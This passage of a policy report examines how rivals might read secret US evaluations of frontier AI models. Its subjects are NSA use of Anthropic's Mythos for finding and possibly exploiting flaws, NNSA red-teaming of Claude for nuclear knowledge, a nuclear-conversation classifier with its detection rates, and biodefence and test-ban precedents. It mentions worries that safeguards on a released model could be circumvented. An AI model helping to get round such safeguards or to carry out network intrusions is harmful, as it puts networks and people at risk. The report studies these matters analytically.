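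A test on a cyber range does not intrude on anybody's network, so Buchanan's argument does not cover it directly. The argument is still relevant because both kinds of intrusion need the skills that the test measures. News of a foreign test is less frightening than an intrusion but much harder to check, because a state usually has only a media report. A state that catches an intruder can study the code and see which machines it touched.

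### Mythos at the NSA

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could fix their systems before others acquired similar tools. The NSA was reportedly one of the first 40 to get access. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says the agency used the model first on its own systems and then to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's.

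According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, CAISI also had access in April, but CISA, which helps civilian departments and companies defend their networks, did not. The most likely reason is disorder, since the White House was still negotiating over the model. Even so, a foreign reader would have seen an intelligence agency get a tool that its maker advertised as defensive before the main civilian defenders did.

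In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to advise on the model and adapt it. The report relies on two unnamed sources, according to Mail.ru's *СМИ*. One, who was close to Anthropic, said the best way to build an effective defence was to build an effective offence. The other thought Mythos would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that the sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report and Anthropic did not comment, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

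Other outlets retold the story with different degrees of certainty. Curry wrote that the NSA had "begun exploring" offensive use, while Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* described the use as already happening. The full headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* also named China and Iran as the targets, but the article said only that Mythos could be used to break into networks there. An analyst in Beijing who saw only that headline would have read about attacks on China that the unnamed sources had not described.

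A few days later, on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all" classified systems within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, and used it to argue for testing models before release.

The official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press later that month gave a weaker version, which NDTV carried. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. A model that finds a flaw may still fail to exploit it, so the two accounts describe different results.

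Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, then warned against taking the remark literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. That seems plausible, but it was Joshi's own judgement, and he did not cite anyone who had seen the test. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* points out that the NSA has published nothing, so the claim rests on a senator's recollection of what a general told him.

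By then many people had mistaken the test, which the NSA had run on itself, for an attack on the NSA. Social media users announced that the NSA had confirmed a breach. In Russia, Mail.ru's *Economist* carried the story under a headline about Anthropic's AI hacking the agency's secret archives. This misreading made the United States look careless, whereas a testing government would fear looking aggressive.

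The order of events does not prove that the NSA tested Mythos to attack with it. An agency that both defends networks and breaks into them would probably consider both uses for any powerful new tool. If the Financial Times was right about the engineers, the NSA also needed outside help to adapt the model, which suggests that testing alone had not produced a finished weapon. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency also lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of the export-control dispute in June, which would be odd if the NSA were running a carefully planned weapons programme.

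### One general, two agencies

The head of the NSA has also led Cyber Command since the command began work in 2010, so Rudd's dual role is not evidence of American plans for AI. But if separate chiefs ran the testing and the attacks, a foreign analyst could look for signs that results were passing between them. Instead, Rudd both decides which models count as dangerous under the June executive order and commands the people who might attack with them. American law gives the two organisations different powers, but a foreigner cannot see whether their staff keep the work apart.

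Rudd recently set up a task force across the NSA and Cyber Command to get commercial AI models onto the most highly classified American networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico story based on three unnamed people. The task force will assess how to deploy the models safely. Most of its technical experts will come from the NSA's AI Security Center, but a Cyber Command officer will lead it, so an outsider who learned of the safety assessment would see a military hacking command in charge.

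Cyber Command's own testing is openly meant to serve offence as well as defence. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, whose job covers both, told Axios on the record that the command would test and deploy the strongest models it could get. To explain how existing military rules protect civilians, he used the example "If we train a model to go hack an entire country". He said the command would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand and would then check that the model followed its instructions. He also ruled out letting such a tool run without human control.

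A test like that would be a step in preparing an attack, and a rival would be right to call it offensive. It is meant to find out whether a model follows its operators' orders. But a rival who learned only that a command under General Rudd was testing a model's hacking skills could not tell such a test from an evaluation.

Novotny also gave a reason to doubt the earlier suggestion that an interest in foreign models points to defence. He said that Cyber Command was preparing its systems in case its operators wanted to use an open-source model made in China. A Chinese analyst who learned that Americans were testing Chinese models could no longer assume that the Americans were studying a threat.

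### What Chinese speakers have objected to

The official Chinese complaint closest to this issue predates Mythos. At the start of March 2026, a television reporter asked the foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was in talks with leading AI companies about using their tools to automatically search China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for flaws to exploit in a conflict. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered that the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure since before AI, and planting access in it for later use. The exchange appears in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

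If the reports were accurate, Mao did not misread the work they described, because searching another country's grid for weaknesses to use in wartime is preparation for attack, even if it also serves other purposes. She also said that China had expressed its deep concern to Washington "through multiple channels". Private complaints are one sign of real fear, but outsiders have only her word that China made them.

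In a speech in June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos's abilities the equivalent of "cyber-nuclear weapons". *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports Zhou's view that China could not leave such a model in American hands alone. Zhou argued that nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war because each could deter the other, and that China needs an equivalent deterrent in cyberspace. He feared "one-sided transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems for flaws while China could not see what they had found. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* gives the fullest account of the speech.

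Zhou had products to sell, and the more frightening Mythos appears, the easier it is for him to find customers. At the same conference he presented two 360 products, Tu Long Feng, which searches for software flaws, and Yi Tian Zhen, which automates defence. He credited Tu Long Feng with finding 3,432 flaws, a figure that nobody outside the company can check. He said the best Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind the most capable Western ones, and that 360 made up some of the difference by combining models with expert knowledge and other tools.

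Zhou's reading of an American safety measure is more useful evidence. In June the Trump administration closed several models to foreigners, including Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The government feared that people would get round Fable 5's safeguards. Zhou took the ban as proof that Washington wanted an "absolute monopoly" on the ability. More than 100 American security specialists weakened both positions when they wrote to the government that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Still, when a state restricts a dangerous model for safety, outsiders can think it is keeping a weapon to itself, and they could read a classified test the same way.

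Chinese officials reportedly share some of Zhou's worry. Before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States in September, unnamed people told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon. According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which relays the story, the officials also resented being unable to get the model for ordinary use and were drafting possible responses, including sanctions, in case Washington acted first. Some of this may be bargaining before a summit. But the officials were speaking privately, and their anxiety runs against China's public enthusiasm for AI, so it is more believable than a press statement would be.

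The foreign ministry's later complaints were about operations. In August its spokesman Lin Jian accused the NSA of planting the means to disrupt China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time, according to Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*. China's Ministry of State Security had first made that charge in October 2025. Lin did not mention AI tests, but if Chinese officials believe the NSA has already broken into their infrastructure, they will be strongly suspicious of anything else it does, and might react to news of an AI test in the same way.

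Not every Chinese commentator was alarmed. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated one who described the restricted release as a gamble on responsible AI, in which Anthropic showed the world what the model could do and refused to let it act. The commentator accepted that publishing a threat could prompt people to defend themselves, but added that nobody yet knew whether the gamble was right.

### Russian commentary

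The Украина.ру article appeared on 25 April, before the reports of offensive use. Its title asks whether Mythos is a killer AI in the Pentagon's service or a great hoax, and the author makes a case for each. For the first, the author cites test results, including a simulated attack on a company network that Mythos completed in 32 steps and that would normally take a team of hackers weeks. The author also describes the American military's use of another Anthropic model, Claude, to help choose targets in the war with Iran.

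The sceptical half of the article cites the security company Aisle, whose analysts found that smaller, cheaper open models could discover many of the same flaws. The author suggests that Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger to impress investors. Foreign readers can evidently doubt a frightening test result as well as overreact to it. The article does not treat the testing itself as hostile.

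Russian officials have spoken in more general terms. On 27 May, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov complained that the biggest AI developers were working as contractors for armed forces and intelligence services, helping them with reconnaissance, planning and targeting, according to Kommersant's *МИД РФ*. MK.ru's *В МИД России заявили о цифровом колониализме Запада* (2026) reported that another foreign ministry official, Andrei Akulchev, said in October that Western states had once hidden their offensive hacking but now wrote it into their doctrines. Alimov's charge would cover a company that sent engineers to the NSA, but neither man mentioned an evaluation.

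By November Russian specialists on a panel at AI Journey, a Russian technology conference, were asking whether the country's organisations could repel attacks by models of the Mythos class, according to Lenta.ru's *На AI Journey рассказали о защите от киберугроз нового класса* (2026). They would need to ask this even if they thought the American tests were defensive, because criminals may eventually get similar models.

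| Who spoke, in 2026 | What the speaker objected to or feared | On behalf of a government? |
|---|---|---|
| Mao Ning, March | A reported plan to search Chinese networks for flaws | Yes |
| Украина.ру, April | A model, or the publicity around it | No, though the site is state-owned |
| Alexander Alimov, May | AI companies' work for armed forces and intelligence services | Yes |
| Zhou Hongyi, June | A model, and American control of it | No |
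| Lin Jian, August | Alleged NSA operations | Yes |
| Unnamed Chinese officials, before the September summit | A model that could become a weapon | Not publicly |
| Andrei Akulchev, October | Western offensive hacking and doctrine | Yes |
| AI Journey panel, November | Attacks by models like Mythos | No |

None of these speakers named a classified evaluation. They may know too little about the tests to complain, or they may run similar tests and not want to set a precedent. They may also have complained in private. The simplest explanation is that, as in the earlier worked example, news of a test does little to change the views of a government that already believes the NSA is attacking it.

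### How Americans read Chinese testing

American officials have been no more specific about China. In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA jointly accused Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Their complaint was about how the companies built their models. No American official has publicly called a classified Chinese evaluation offensive, perhaps because no such evaluation has come to light.

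Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged it "highly likely" that China would frequently use AI in hacking operations by 2028. Global Times reported in *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* that Chinese official Mao Ning called this speculation without evidence. An American official might make the same objection if China predicted that the NSA would turn its test results into attacks.

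The American security company CrowdStrike came closer to complaining about testing. It claimed that hackers had attacked South Korean financial institutions with AI tools developed in China for penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. China's foreign ministry rejected the claim, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM rejects CrowdStrike hacking claims, urges global AI cybersecurity rules*. Even if CrowdStrike is right, that would not show that the tools' developers intended the attacks, since anyone who obtains such a tool can misuse it.

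Foreign readers have treated 360's Tu Long Feng much as Zhou treated Mythos. The News International headlined its 2026 article *New AI weapon?* and noted that the United States has blacklisted 360 over alleged links to the Chinese military and intelligence services, links that 360 denies. Iasiello's article presents Zhou's speech as evidence of what "Chinese officials" think, although Zhou runs a private company. Chinese readers could likewise mistake an Anthropic engineer's remarks for the views of US officials.

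Americans have a particular reason to worry about what happens to security flaws found in China. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules also forbid anyone to give undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting requirement might be helping Chinese state hackers, whose use of previously unknown flaws had increased. A year later, researchers for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced how reported flaws could reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations as well as counter-intelligence.

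A Chinese AI test that uncovered real flaws could therefore supply the state's hackers even if its designers wanted only to repair software. Iasiello reports 360's claim that Chinese authorities had validated more than 100 flaws found by its AI. An American reader may take this as evidence of a stockpile, but officials might equally have been checking that the flaws were real before getting them repaired. American agencies face a similar suspicion because a review process lets them keep a flaw secret if officials decide that its intelligence value outweighs the risk. However, American law does not generally require private companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government.

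In one case, American officials concluded that Chinese hackers had turned the result of a public test into a weapon. In November 2018 a researcher from 360 won $200,000 at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, by taking control of an iPhone. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that American intelligence had matched his exploit to one that hackers used to spy on Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority in western China. It is not publicly known how the hackers got it. They could use it against fully updated phones for about two months, until Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019.

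## How might secret nuclear evaluations be read?

Unlike a secret hacking test, which can leave behind working exploits for American hackers to use, a secret test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge gives the United States almost nothing new, because the people who grade the answers already know how to build the weapon. But those people work for or with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which also maintains the American arsenal and whose laboratories use AI models in other national security work. A rival that learns only that a nuclear weapons agency is asking an AI model secret questions could suspect several things, some much more frightening than others.

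### What a nuclear evaluation asks

A nuclear evaluation tests whether a model gives meaningful help to a state or group trying to get its first nuclear weapon. A model that repeats a physics textbook gives no such help, since they could read the textbook themselves. Testers look for answers that would save time, replace an expert or prevent a mistake.

To judge this, testers have to know the right answers, which American law restricts. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists until the government releases it. So only cleared staff can write the most revealing questions or grade the replies. Even telling a company that its model answered correctly would confirm the answer. A company that wrote its own questions from public material could not tell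 a dangerous reply from a confident mistake. In a hacking test, by contrast, anyone can see whether the model has retrieved a hidden string.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. According to its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the experts found it hard to make progress without classified information. The forum therefore concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, and it hopes to design tests for these that use no classified information.

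Tests of whether a model could plan the sabotage of a nuclear plant would be easier to explain to foreign governments, but their subject might worry those governments more. Such a model would be useful against any country that has a nuclear plant, while an American weapons designer would learn nothing new from a model that could explain how to build a bomb.

The experts also thought that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, not knowledge. If they are right, most proliferators would still be far from a weapon even with help from a model that had a perfect score. Testing is still worthwhile, because a state that already has the material, or a group that steals some, would then need the knowledge.

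### The NNSA's work with Anthropic

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that, in a top-secret environment, NNSA experts were red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning that they posed as malicious users and tried to draw out dangerous answers. The scores are not public.

After a year of this, the NNSA and Anthropic started work on a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic announced it in August 2025. It labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or harmless, so the company can spot people seeking help with a weapon without flagging students and nuclear engineers.

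The NNSA and Anthropic could not pool everything they knew, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from the NNSA to generate several hundred artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. The NNSA checked the labels, and the two sides repeated the process to make the classifier more precise.

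In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Because every error was a missed concerning prompt, these figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

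That uncertainty matters because real users rarely ask for help with a bomb. In an invented example, 20 out of 100,000 conversations are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 19 of the 20 but also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic did see false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, including conversations about news from the Middle East. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know the company had switched it on.

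The classifier gives a foreign analyst some evidence that the secret tests are defensive, because someone designing American warheads has no use for a tool that detects amateurs' questions about them. But a government can build such a tool and also use AI in its weapons programme, so the analyst can infer little from the classifier about the laboratories' other work.

It is not publicly known whether the nuclear evaluations continued after February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. He gave the order after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology. The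 statement did not mention the evaluations. The NSA's reported use of Mythos later in the year suggests that the order did not end all of the government's work with Anthropic.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the fullest public description of US testing of AI for nuclear risks. President Biden signed it that October, and it is no longer in force. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) responsible for unclassified tests of most dangers, but gave nuclear risk to the Energy Department.

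The Energy Department, acting mainly through the NNSA, had 120 days to seek the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, in close coordination with the institute and the NSA. It was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, write automated tests, give human testers a way to question the models and arrange the secure transfer of companies' models. It was to complete a first evaluation within 180 days, and no more than 30 days after receiving the model. At least once a year, it had to report to the President on its findings, on whether the test methods were good enough and on any corrections needed, such as steps to stop restricted data from leaking.

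One of the memorandum's instructions would look bad from abroad. It told the Energy Department to test models as they were and also, where appropriate, "with fine-tuning or other modifications that could enhance performance". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected material. The defensive reason for doing this is the same as for removing safeguards, which is that someone who stole the model could do it too. But a rival could say, with some truth, that a nuclear weapons agency was training an AI model to be better at nuclear weapons.

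The drafters knew that foreigners might misread such work, and asked for safeguards to ensure that chemical and biological evaluations "are not misconstrued as offensive capability development". They made no such request for nuclear or hacking evaluations. The memorandum does not explain the difference, but treaties ban chemical and biological weapons entirely, so a test that looked like weapons development would look like a violation. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, and its officials may have thought that a nuclear evaluation would add little to what rivals already assumed.

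All these deadlines fell after Trump took office in January 2025. The reports were to go to the President, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the NNSA met the deadlines. In June 2026 Trump rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

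The public text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains no order to test models for nuclear risk, but it gives the Energy Department work that could include such tests, including joint red-teaming with companies and planning an "AI test range for national security use cases". The White House also promised a classified annex by 3 September. The NNSA may well still be testing models, since nothing in the new text forbids it and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing by other agencies. But foreign governments no longer have a public document that states the purpose of the tests, and they must guess what the secret annex contains.

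Readers have already interpreted the change differently. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an Arms Control Association article, Klare (2026) treats the new memorandum and the June order on hacking tests as signs of a more cautious administration. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese account from Fudan University, introduces the memorandum as an instruction to the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

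### Three activities that outsiders could confuse

A report that American nuclear laboratories are working with an advanced AI model could refer to any of three activities.

| Activity | What the staff want to know | What they need | What a nuclear-armed rival could fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for proliferation risk | Could this model help someone build a first bomb? | Weapons experts who can grade the answers | Very little from the test itself |
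| Weapons stewardship | Will American warheads still work? | Warhead data, experiments and supercomputers | A more reliable or more advanced American arsenal |
| Finding or disabling nuclear forces | Where are the rival's missiles, and can they be stopped from launching? | Satellite images, intercepted signals and access to networks | The loss of its ability to retaliate |

Stewardship means maintaining the arsenal without nuclear explosions, and AI is becoming part of it. In August 2025, the month Anthropic announced the classifier, the NNSA (2025) reported that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, to speed up national security research. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem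 now* (2026). Congress has also given the Energy Department $150 million for AI work between its laboratories and industry, fifteen times CAISI's annual budget. That figure comes from a research intern at CSIS, a Washington think tank, whose *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* also predicts that AI will help find faults in the stockpile.

The laboratories that design American nuclear weapons also help to test AI models for danger. NIST lists Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia among the first members of the TRAINS Taskforce. American officials have sometimes mentioned both kinds of work in the same sentence. In the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, said the government had a duty to "evaluate its potential impacts and harness AI for nuclear and national security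 missions".

Work on finding or disabling nuclear forces would alarm a nuclear-armed rival most. Such a state deters attack by being able to strike back, so it hides missiles on trucks and submarines and protects the communications that carry its launch orders. An opponent that could find enough of the missiles, or block the orders, might strike first and expect little retaliation. AI could conceivably help with both tasks, by searching satellite images for launchers and by breaking into command networks, a danger that researchers have explored in wargames. A state that feared this could build more missiles. It could also put its missiles on higher alert or let local commanders launch them, and either step would make an accidental launch more likely. China has particular reason to worry, because its arsenal is much smaller than America's, so an attacker would have fewer weapons to find.

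Work that Americans regard as defensive can feed the same fear. According to Salem, The Washington Post reported that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon came to a head over a hypothetical nuclear attack. They disagreed about whether the armed forces could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States. A rival may reason that missile defences would work best after an American first strike, when only a few of the rival's missiles were left to intercept.

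### Does a proliferation test justify the fear?

A proliferation test, which checks whether a model can explain how to build a bomb, on its own gives a nuclear-armed rival almost no reason to fear for its missiles, because the results do not help anyone find a submarine. The testers need weapons designers to grade the answers, whereas a search for launchers requires intelligence analysts and fresh sensor data. The National Reconnaissance Office's tests of AI for satellite tasking are much more relevant to that fear.

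The test doesn't improve American weapons much, since the graders already know the right answers. A capable model might suggest something they hadn't thought of. But a laboratory that wanted new ideas about warheads would give the model its real problems and data, as it might in stewardship work, rather than questions a beginner would ask.

A rival's best argument for suspicion is that, as with a hacking test, the laboratory's staff keep their skill at directing the model after the evaluation. They may also have the model itself inside a classified facility, where it can do many other kinds of work. Memorandum-11 directs defence, intelligence and energy officials to set up exchanges of data and models for shared missions, so other agencies may get the model too. A rival could reasonably treat a nuclear evaluation as weak evidence that the United States is ready to use the model in other secret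 work. But the United States has openly announced such uses, so the evaluation adds little even to this suspicion.

A rival worried about its nuclear forces has more reason to watch the hacking tests than the NNSA's nuclear evaluations, though the word "nuclear" could lead it to focus on the NNSA's work. A model that can take over a simulated company network has some of the skills needed to attack a real command network, although military networks should be much harder to reach.

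If a state without nuclear weapons tested whether an AI model could help build them, even a sincere safety test could resemble the early stages of a weapons programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of these states from building nuclear weapons, but their experts would have to know how to build them to grade the model's answers properly. These states could avoid the problem by instead testing whether models help with theft and sabotage, as the Frontier Model Forum proposes, or by relying on a nuclear-armed ally's results.

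Americans could also misread a rival. CSIS warns that a foreign spy who broke into a weapons laboratory to steal a company's AI model might seem to be scouting American nuclear systems. The most sensitive weapons networks are not connected to the internet, but AI projects often run on less protected systems around them. Bringing companies' models into the laboratories gives spies another reason to break in.

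### The precedent of subcritical experiments

Nuclear laboratories have long faced a similar problem with subcritical experiments, which use chemical explosives on nuclear material such as plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) uses them to learn how ageing plutonium affects its warheads. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992. By June 2023 it had conducted 33 subcritical experiments underground in Nevada and planned to conduct about three a year by the end of the decade, according to *Remarks by NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at the CTBT* (Hruby, 2023).

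The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size. The United States signed it in 1996 but never ratified it, and it has not entered into force. The United States interprets the treaty as allowing subcritical experiments but banning any that produce even a tiny nuclear explosion. The two can look the same from outside, because both involve tunnels, explosives, secrecy and weapons scientists. A very small nuclear explosion inside a strong container might not register on distant instruments.

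The Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* warns that a rival could mistake a subcritical experiment for a banned test, or allege that it was one. Governments have voiced such suspicions. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, and a State Department report the next year raised concerns about digging and explosive containment chambers at China's Lop Nur site. Both countries denied breaking the moratorium. In October 2023 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, suggested that the United States might be making preparations at its Nevada site.

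In June 2023, Hruby had proposed a way to check these suspicions. She told a conference on the treaty that the United States was open to working with others on a system of reciprocal observation, in which each country would bring radiation detectors to the other's subcritical experiments to confirm that no banned explosion had taken place. The detectors would have to do this without revealing the experiment's design, much as warhead inspectors have to recognise a weapon without learning how it works. She also said that the NNSA was considering live video, and that she looked forward to working with Russia and China. No such system existed yet, and she was offering to negotiate one.

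The NNSA later took arms control and nonproliferation experts to the underground laboratory at the Nevada site where the experiments take place. Such a tour shows openness, but visitors can't tell from it what happens during an experiment. No reciprocal observation with Russia or China is publicly known to have followed. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty a few months after Hruby's speech, saying it wanted to mirror the American position.

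American openness then seems to have declined. The last publicly known subcritical experiments took place in May 2024, and the next was due in April 2025, according to Exchange Monitor, a nuclear weapons trade publication. When its reporters asked whether the April experiment had happened, the NNSA's acting administrator did not comment. In a television interview that autumn, Trump said Russia and China were testing in secret and he wanted the United States to test its own weapons. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, had given a different account, saying the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

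Subcritical experiments have two features that make reassurance easier and that AI tests lack. The treaty draws a line, though a disputed one, between permitted and prohibited experiments, and on-site detectors could in principle show which side of it an experiment fell on. However, the United States has less to hide from a nuclear-armed rival in an AI test, because a subcritical experiment is work on American warheads.

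In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. China rejected the accusation. The head of the organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. However, the network reliably detects only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could have missed a smaller one.

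## What happened when secret biodefence research came under suspicion?

Biodefence, the effort to protect people from germ weapons, is the closest long-running parallel to secret AI testing. Defenders may have to make a new strain of anthrax to find out whether a vaccine stops it, much as AI evaluators have a model try to break into a network to see whether it can. Governments have argued for more than fifty years about which biological research is defensive, and they have both suspected harmless work and missed real weapons programmes.

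### What the treaty permits

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins unless both the kind and the amount are justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same flask of anthrax can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons plant. A second clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes, with no exception for protective work.

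A 1969 British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons. American and Soviet diplomats left research out of the final text, according to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* (Leitenberg, 2004). President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but his policy still allowed research into offensive germ warfare if defenders needed it to decide how to protect people.

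In 1970 Leitenberg, an American arms control scholar, studied whether offensive research could be told apart from defensive research. He concluded that it perhaps could, but that the judgement depended largely on what the observer already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. He admitted that this reasoning was circular. Some Chinese officials saw little difference between the two kinds of research. In April 2001 Long Zhou, an arms control official in China's foreign ministry, told a meeting in Beijing that defensive research "can easily be offensive".

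### Three American projects

Five months later, on 4 September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed three secret American projects in a New York Times article, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*.

The CIA began the first, Clear Vision, in 1997. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet bomb that released germs as a fine mist. After failing to obtain one, it had a contractor, Battelle, build a replica, fill it with a harmless substitute for germs and measure how the mist spread in different atmospheric conditions. The replica had no fuse, and intelligence officials said it could not have worked as a weapon.

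In the second project, Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy. The agency wanted to know whether a terrorist or hostile state could do the same, and whether the purchases, construction or production would reveal the factory. The factory made only a harmless substitute.

The third, Jefferson, included a plan to make a more dangerous form of anthrax. Russian scientists had put genes from a food-poisoning bacterium into anthrax, and in 1997 they published evidence that the new strain overcame Russia's vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers with a different vaccine and wanted to know whether it would work against the new strain. Russia repeatedly promised a sample but never sent one. The Defense Intelligence Agency then planned to recreate the strain,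 and the Pentagon gave final approval in October 2001. According to Leitenberg, the Army's biodefence institute had earlier declined to repeat the Russian work because doing so might break the treaty.

The White House acknowledged the research on the day the article appeared and called it purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001). Government lawyers had approved each project because they judged its purpose protective. A White House lawyer who led a review of Clear Vision by several departments had reached the same conclusion. After the tests, however, a State Department official argued that the treaty forbade building even part of a germ bomb, whatever the reason. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the administration's reading a "gross misrepresentation", according to Brugger in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*.

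The argument that the research had a protective purpose is stronger for the other two projects than for Clear Vision. Testing a vaccine that soldiers are already receiving is a protective reason to hold a small amount of anthrax, and Bacchus produced no dangerous germs. Clear Vision's replica bomb falls under the treaty's clause on weapons, and critics said a protective motive made no difference under that clause. The CIA could answer that it had not designed the replica for hostile purposes. The treaty provides no court to decide between these readings.

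Foreign governments said little. Leitenberg found that Germany and Australia defended the American programme at the talks in Geneva, while Iran and China criticised it only mildly. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would help other countries pass off questionable work as biodefence. The anthrax plan worried Russians, according to an Associated Press headline listed by the Acronym Institute (2001), although Russian scientists had made the original strain. The attacks of 11 September, a week after the article, drew attention away from the subject.

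James Leonard, who led the American delegation when the treaty was negotiated, offered another explanation for the quiet. He told Brugger that arguable violations rarely become big issues unless a government takes them up for its own reasons. He thought the research was not illegal but "foolish", because the United States should have done it openly.

### The yearly declarations

Governments already had a way to be open about this work. In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure, a step short of arms control that states take to reduce doubt about each other's activities. They expanded the exchange in 1991 and now report on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories, relevant laws and any past weapons programmes.

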